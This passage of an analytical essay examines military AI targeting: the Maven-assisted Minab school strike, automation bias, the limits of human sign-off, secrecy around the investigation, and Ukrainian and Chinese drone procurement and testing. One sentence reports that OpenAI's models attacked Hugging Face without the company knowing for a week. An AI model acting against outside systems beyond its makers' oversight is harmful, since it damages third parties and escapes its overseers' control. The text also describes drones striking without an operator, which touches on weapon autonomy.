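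There is little doubt that the United States carried out the strike, although President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica noted that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in this war. Within days, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. As of June, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026), the US government had officially admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

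AI's role is much less certain. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a fuller Bloomberg account, which drew on people involved in the internal review. In that account, Maven took the outdated label from military records and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff then trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

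Both accounts can be true, because people left the wrong label in the records and Maven passed it on. No public evidence shows whether Claude handled this target, or that software ordered the strike.

Planners working without AI could also have hit the school, since their records would have been just as wrong. But according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Someone with an extra hour might have looked at a recent photograph. If those sources are right, Minab is another case of automation bias, like that of the Patriot crews in 2003. The pressure came from the opening of a war the United States had started, not from a rival's progress in AI.

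### Was a human decision enough?

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission lists witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had argued in May that the scale of AI-enabled war would test the limits of protecting civilians (*The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, 2026).

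Defenders of the system say people still make the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has confirmed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports targeting and AI that controls it. David Petraeus, another retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab.

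They are probably right about that, but it does not answer the witnesses' objection. An officer's approval is a useful check only if the officer can find errors that the software missed. If Maven recommends a building because a record labels it as a naval base, and the officer checks by opening the same record, the officer will see the same label even if it is wrong. Sandia's engineers had the same concern when they required that no single accident be able to defeat both of a bomb's safety systems.

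Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill from three House members would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill has a similar weakness, because the DIA's record at Minab was a non-AI source and it was wrong. The rule would have helped only if it had required the second source to be independent of the first, or at least recent.

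More automation might have helped. Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. A computer could check all 13,000 targets this way, which no team of analysts could do quickly. But commanders had reportedly already bypassed one set of warnings, and they could bypass these too.

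### The investigation that stayed inside

A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, carried out the official investigation and reportedly submitted the report in April. The report went to Central Command, which had carried out the strike and has kept it since. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting". In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release it.

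The Pentagon released its findings within about seven weeks of the Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but nearly eight months after Minab, it had not announced a release date.

Some of the delay may have an innocent explanation. An American official told CNN that the investigation needed more work because the failures went back years and involved many layers. The official also said the inquiry replaced the DIA's usual detailed review of a strike because the investigators had to be independent of any agency involved in the mistake. That concern is reasonable because the DIA oversees the databases that contained the error.

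CNN's other sources disputed this and said both reviews could have run at the same time. They believed Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Analysts who remember this may hesitate to report bad news, even in secret reports.

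The secrecy also affected others in the military. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. In 1991, soldiers died at Dhahran partly because poor communication kept information about Patriot's clock from reaching the crew in time, whereas Central Command reportedly restricted the interview findings on purpose.

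Official testers face similar obstacles. When the independent test office classifies a report, the law requires it to also give Congress an unclassified version. Senator Warren's office cited this rule in an August letter objecting to the removal of the test office's public reports. Her office also wrote that Hegseth's reorganisation had restricted the testers' access to the secure rooms where they must do classified work.

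### What outsiders can learn about a commercial model

Public use of Claude differs greatly from military use of Maven. If Claude gives a member of the public a dangerous answer, that person can post it online, and thousands of others can try the same question within hours without the company's permission.

| Question after a failure | Commercial model | Maven at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Usually, while the model is still on sale | No, the system and its data are classified |
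| Can they measure how often it happens? | Yes, by running many tests | No, and the few public accuracy figures are old |
| Can victims demand internal documents? | Sometimes, through a lawsuit | Very unlikely |
| Who investigates? | The company, researchers, journalists and sometimes courts | An unnamed general, with journalists relying on leaks |

Kane and Chaudhry, for example, can cite the public test HalluLens, in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but anyone can run similar tests on newer ones.

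Companies also keep secrets, and outsiders cannot test models that only a company's staff use. Even OpenAI did not know for a week that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Public tests also do not show how a model performs after Palantir has connected it to classified data. Openness makes faults easier to find but does not ensure that companies fix them.

### What secrecy protects

Militaries have good reasons to keep some failures secret. For example, an enemy who knew which camouflage confused Maven would use it. This does not justify hiding everything about Minab, because Iran already knows that the building was a school, and the senators asked only for an unclassified account.

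Confidential investigations can also be more honest than public ones. After an aircraft crash, the American armed forces run a safety investigation, separate from any disciplinary inquiry, in which witnesses can be promised confidentiality. A pilot who admits a mistake there may help prevent another crash. Companies worried about lawsuits and their share price have less reason to be frank. Sandia's engineers also found and fixed dangerous faults in nuclear weapons largely in secret, but they had decades to persuade officials, while Central Command was choosing targets hour by hour.

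Members of Congress with security clearances can ask questions that journalists cannot. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) questioned Cooper in a classified session in May before its public hearing. This oversight depends on members wanting to know and on officials telling them. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, published in the first weeks of the war, quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, as saying there was "never a situation where a human's not in the loop". Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the committee, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes, and added, "My plate is full already." Adam Smith, its top Democrat, wanted much more information and promised to push for classified briefings.

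On balance, secrecy probably made the military slower to learn from Minab. Accident boards and closed hearings can make up for a lack of publicity, but only if the findings reach people who can act on them.

### Why silence is not evidence of safety

Suppose one targeting system makes no serious mistakes in a year and another makes ten, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming public. There is still about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) that none of the second system's mistakes become public that year. Someone who initially thought the two systems were equally likely should be only about 63 percent confident of having the safe one after a year with no reported mistakes. If each mistake had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, as it might with a popular chatbot, all ten would stay hidden less than one time in 1,000, so a year without reports would be strong evidence of safety.

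The Minab school strike became public because the victims were schoolchildren, there was video, the missile was a type that only one side was known to have, and Iran's government wanted the world to see the damage. A strike on a family whose house was wrongly listed as a barracks might get far less attention. About two hours after the school strike, a missile killed 21 people at a gym in Lamerd where a girls' volleyball team was practising. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) reports that the gym was also down the road from an Iranian base. The public evidence does not show whether Maven had any part in that strike.

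One known mistake among 13,000 targets therefore doesn't show that the system is very accurate. Iranian opposition media documented 1,701 civilian deaths in the war. Some may have died in lawful attacks on military targets, and some because of other mistakes. Cooper told Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that the US military was not investigating any report of civilian casualties outside Minab.

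## Ukraine and China: two other militaries under pressure

The United States has a huge military budget, a Congress that writes testing rules and no enemy on its borders, so the Pentagon's record may be a poor guide to how other armed forces will treat AI. Ukraine is fighting a larger neighbour for its survival and changes its drones every few months. China is preparing for a possible war with the United States but has not fought a major war since 1979.

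### How a Ukrainian drone gets its AI

The most common strike weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching live video. Radio jamming often cuts the link before the drone arrives. Ukrainian companies therefore sell guidance modules, a camera and a small computer about the size of a bar of soap. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how a pilot uses one of the most popular:

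1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video.
2. After confirming the target, the pilot locks the software on to it.
3. The software steers the drone into the target, even if the link fails.
4. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

One company, The Fourth Law, sells its module for $50 to $100. Companies pay for development themselves until they have a working prototype. The defence ministry then tests and approves the product, and almost 700 front-line units may buy approved equipment directly, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. Products sold through Brave1, the state's defence innovation body, reportedly also need a legal and ethical review. Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how this review works. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to regulate military AI.

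Many units now order online. Ukrainska Pravda's *Less corruption, more competition* (2026) describes a state marketplace where 218 units could choose among 536 products from 140 manufacturers and receive anything in stock within ten days. The state pays only after delivery. Officials deliberately kept missiles and artillery shells under the older, stricter process. The marketplace is fairly new and supplied just 7 percent of FPV drones in 2025.

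Feedback also reaches developers quickly. Ukraine listens for incoming drones with a network of microphones, and when Russia introduces a new model, engineers need about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software on every sensor. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rarely a problem for American forces, and Russian jammers defeated it. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times to learn from users, and the company produced a drone that resists jamming. This is good evidence for Jeffrey Ding's view that developers who rarely meet users build unsafe or useless systems.

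### How often the drones hit

In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Drawing on interviews a year later, CSIS reported hit rates of 10 to 20 percent for drones without AI guidance and 70 to 80 percent for drones with it. At 12 percent, a unit needs about eight drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs one or two.

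These figures come largely from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom have products to sell. They are also based on a generous definition of a hit. The software will usually guide the weapon to a tank, but the weapon may not strike the part where the explosive would do the most damage.

Small trials can also make a product look better than it is. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a front-line unit testing The Fourth Law's module hit its targets with all of its first ten launches. A module with a true hit rate of 74 percent would hit with all ten about one time in 20.

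Other AI drones have done much worse. Soldiers who tried the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, reportedly found in 2025 that many could not fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputed this, according to the German broadcaster DW. The German government was paying for thousands of these drones, so the soldiers who complained were not the ones buying them. A Ukrainian unit that spends its own budget can order a different drone.

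A faulty drone first endangers its crew, who may have exposed their position for nothing, and the infantry who were counting on the strike. The manufacturer has to replace faulty goods bought through the marketplace and may lose future orders, a stronger penalty than American weapons makers often face. But when Ukrainska Pravda looked at the marketplace in 2026, only procurement officers could post reviews, not the soldiers who flew the drones. The riflemen who needed cleaning brushes for the M16 had much the same problem. Ukrainian officials planned to extend review access to the brigade workshops that repair the drones.

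### Two hits out of three

Ukraine held its first large test of AI guidance under common rules in September 2026, when its forces were already using more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Seven companies entered, with up to three attempts each. Six hit the target twice and were recommended for procurement.

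A test this short can identify a very bad drone but cannot distinguish a mediocre one from a good one. If attempts are independent and each hits with probability *p*, the drone passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% |

The ministry mentions no decoys, jamming or civilian traffic in the scenario. Its test was therefore closer to a buyer's trial than to American operational testing, and it came after fielding instead of before. That is defensible under the circumstances, because an extra month of trials would have left pilots with drones that missed most of the time, and people also die when drones miss.

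### What combat tests and what it misses

Combat exposes some faults faster than any test range could. If a drone cannot cope with a new jammer, it misses, the crew sees the miss, and the unit can order another model. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and NATO are building new kind of wartime procurement* adds that manufacturers receive continuous data on impacts, strike distances and how their drones fail. This part of the Ukrainian record closely fits Michael Horowitz's argument that militaries want reliable weapons.

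Rare mistakes are harder for a single unit to notice. Suppose a guidance module confuses a civilian van with a military truck once in 1,000 strikes. A unit that carries out 50 strikes a month would expect one such mistake every 20 months and might well blame bad luck. Across 100,000 strikes there would be about 100, but only someone who collected reports from every unit could see the pattern. Ukrainian soldiers earn points for destroying and damaging enemy targets and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to record every success but little reason to report mistakes.

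Evidence also tends to disappear. The drone explodes, and the software is most useful when jamming has cut the video and the pilot cannot see what the drone is doing. A reconnaissance drone overhead may or may not record the strike.

In one reported experiment, drones near Bakhmut searched for targets and attacked them with no link to an operator, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky told New Scientist. Syzov (2026), who summarised the article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that people later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area. This shows that the drones could attack without help, but not what else they might have attacked or whether anyone could have stopped them. Ukraine has not widely adopted this method.

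Officially, a person still decides on every strike. But the software increasingly finds the target too, and one soldier told Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that "you might not even see this target" when the AI marks it from a kilometre away. A pilot who cannot see the target is poorly placed to correct the software, much like an officer who checks Maven's recommendation against the record it came from. The problem may soon grow, as President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

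A good record at the front may not predict performance elsewhere either. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, so software that recognises a tank has not necessarily identified an enemy. CSIS reports that dense towns, fog and decoys often confuse both algorithms and trained operators. A module that works over a field with no civilians could perform much worse in a city, and its combat statistics would not show this beforehand.

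Combat does supply realistic data, which ordinary tests need most. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate set of images, including some of tanks under netting or hidden in bushes, to measure how often a model raises a false alarm. Such tests can find mistakes that no crew would notice. Ukraine could do much more of this testing without slowing deliveries.

### What China's military writes about AI

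Most of what outsiders know about AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from speeches, journals and purchasing notices that Chinese institutions chose to publish and foreign researchers chose to translate. These texts are decent evidence of what Chinese officers want and worry about, but weak evidence of what their units actually use. China publishes no equivalent of a GAO report.

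In 2017 Xi Jinping called for faster "intelligentisation" of China's military, meaning the integration of AI and related technologies across the whole force. Goussac and Boulanin connect this to a strategy of striking weak points in American systems, such as communications links and supply lines. China showed AI-powered drones at its military parade in September 2025, as *Autonomous Systems Wage War* notes, but the display does not show whether they work.

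Chinese specialists' writing is much less confident than the speeches. Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The specialists worried about shortages of good military data, weak sensors and networks, immature testing, and whether commanders could trust AI at all. For data, the PLA has to rely mostly on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars, while Ukraine's surveillance systems produce tens of terabytes a day from a real war.

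These complaints do not prove that the PLA is cautious. An engineer who writes that testing is inadequate may want a bigger testing budget, and the officer who decides on fielding may never read the article. American testers published many warnings about missile defense before President Bush deployed it.

### What the purchasing records show

Procurement records are harder to dismiss, because somebody is spending money. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and maintenance or logistics. They estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which was not far from American spending at the time. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou,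 2025), identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. Many of the suppliers were fairly young private companies, so China has competing suppliers too. (The two totals cover different periods and methods, so they do not measure growth.)

Some companies moved quickly. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled in February a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI, only weeks after DeepSeek released its best-known model. Reuters also found DeepSeek in several military tenders. Tenders and unveilings are evidence that units want a system and companies want to sell it, but not that soldiers have it or that anyone has tested it in realistic conditions.

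The records also contain little information about how well Chinese buyers check what they receive. In 2023 the PLA's equipment department publicly asked for reports of procurement corruption dating back to 2017. The Communist Party later expelled two former defence ministers for bribery, including one who had run that department. If suppliers can bribe officials to approve their products, a passed test provides very little evidence that a product works.

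### Does party control make the PLA cautious?

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, and political commissars share authority with commanders. A machine that picks its own targets would take decisions away from both. Party leaders who fear losing control of their officers might fear an unpredictable machine even more. Commentaries in the army's newspaper have argued that AI should support commanders, not replace them. The Party's concern with control is the best reason to expect Chinese caution, at least about keeping humans in charge of AI.

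The same distrust of officers could also make AI more attractive. For about a decade, Chinese military media have complained about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Leaders who believe this may prefer software that sends the centre's instructions straight to the front. Such a system would be under tight political control but could still be unreliable, and a junior officer might hesitate to overrule it.

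China's diplomacy is consistent with both readings. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them narrowly. Among other things, a weapon must be impossible to switch off once it has started. This definition excludes almost any weapon a sensible military would want.

Party control probably makes the PLA careful about who gives orders. There is little evidence that it also makes the PLA test carefully, and the purchasing records suggest haste.

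### How lessons spread from one war to other armies

The war in Ukraine can also put pressure on militaries that are not fighting in it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as trading battlefield lessons. By one estimate they cite, China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia uses Iranian designs in Ukraine, and what it learns there feeds back into weapons that Iran gives to armed groups such as Hezbollah. China may therefore be getting some combat experience second-hand.

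The same thing is happening among Ukraine's partners. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years under its Replicator programme, which was inspired by Ukraine, but it fell short. The United States and France have looked at procurement systems like Ukraine's online marketplace, and Ukraine has offered its targeting AI to Britain, according to Litnarovych. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that an American company has collected 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train military AI.

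Armies can copy drones and data more easily than feedback from the front. Half a million hours of video from Ukraine will help a model recognise Russian trucks, but may not help it much to recognise ships near Taiwan. Buyers who adopt Ukraine's short approvals without its daily contact with users would be copying the less safe part of its system.

Lessons from the war can also be exaggerated as they are repeated. In its 2026 paper on defining autonomy, CSIS accepts that no country has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the paper, it warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems" and that the United States therefore cannot remain cautious indefinitely. A planner who remembers only the warning will overestimate Russia's capabilities, which in the race model leads to less safety. Kempkey and colleagues are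 more careful about the consequences, doubting that faster adoption will necessarily make a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones seem to have helped defenders in Ukraine.

### War, rivalry or type of government?

| Question | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|
| What pressure was there? | A war for survival, with an enemy that adapts within months | Rivalry with the United States and orders from the top, but no war |
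| Who could stop fielding? | The ministry, by refusing approval, and units, by not buying | The party and military leadership; no known independent tester |
| Who bore the cost of failure? | Crews and infantry first, then manufacturers; also any civilians hit by mistake | So far mostly the budget; in a war, its soldiers and foreign civilians |
| Who could see the failure? | Crews see misses quickly; hardly anyone tracks rare errors | Insiders, if they dare to report them |

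Comparing Ukraine and China cannot settle which explanation is best, because they differ in almost every respect. Russia is a helpful third case because its government is authoritarian and centralised, like China's, but it is fighting the same war as Ukraine. According to CSIS, Russia has more or less shelved a twenty-year-old plan for a grand, top-down command network and adopted simpler software that grew out of the needs of front-line units. Its engineers have also moved quickly towards autonomy. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that picks its own targets.

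Russia looks more like Ukraine than China in speed and method, which suggests that active war matters more than the type of government. War creates urgency, but it also creates users whose complaints correct some of the mistakes that urgency causes. Rivalry without war seems to create only the urgency. Chinese leaders have demanded intelligentisation since 2017, and Hegseth told the Pentagon in a January memo that "speed wins", but neither military gets anything like Ukraine's daily evidence about what fails.

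The type of government probably matters more for what outsiders can find out. Ukrainska Pravda's reporters used a buyer's account to examine the military marketplace and published its faults during a war. It is hard to imagine a Chinese newspaper doing the same. The type of government may also affect how much a military cares about civilians, but the evidence here is too thin to tell how much of China's record reflects its choices and how much reflects the fact that it isn't at war.
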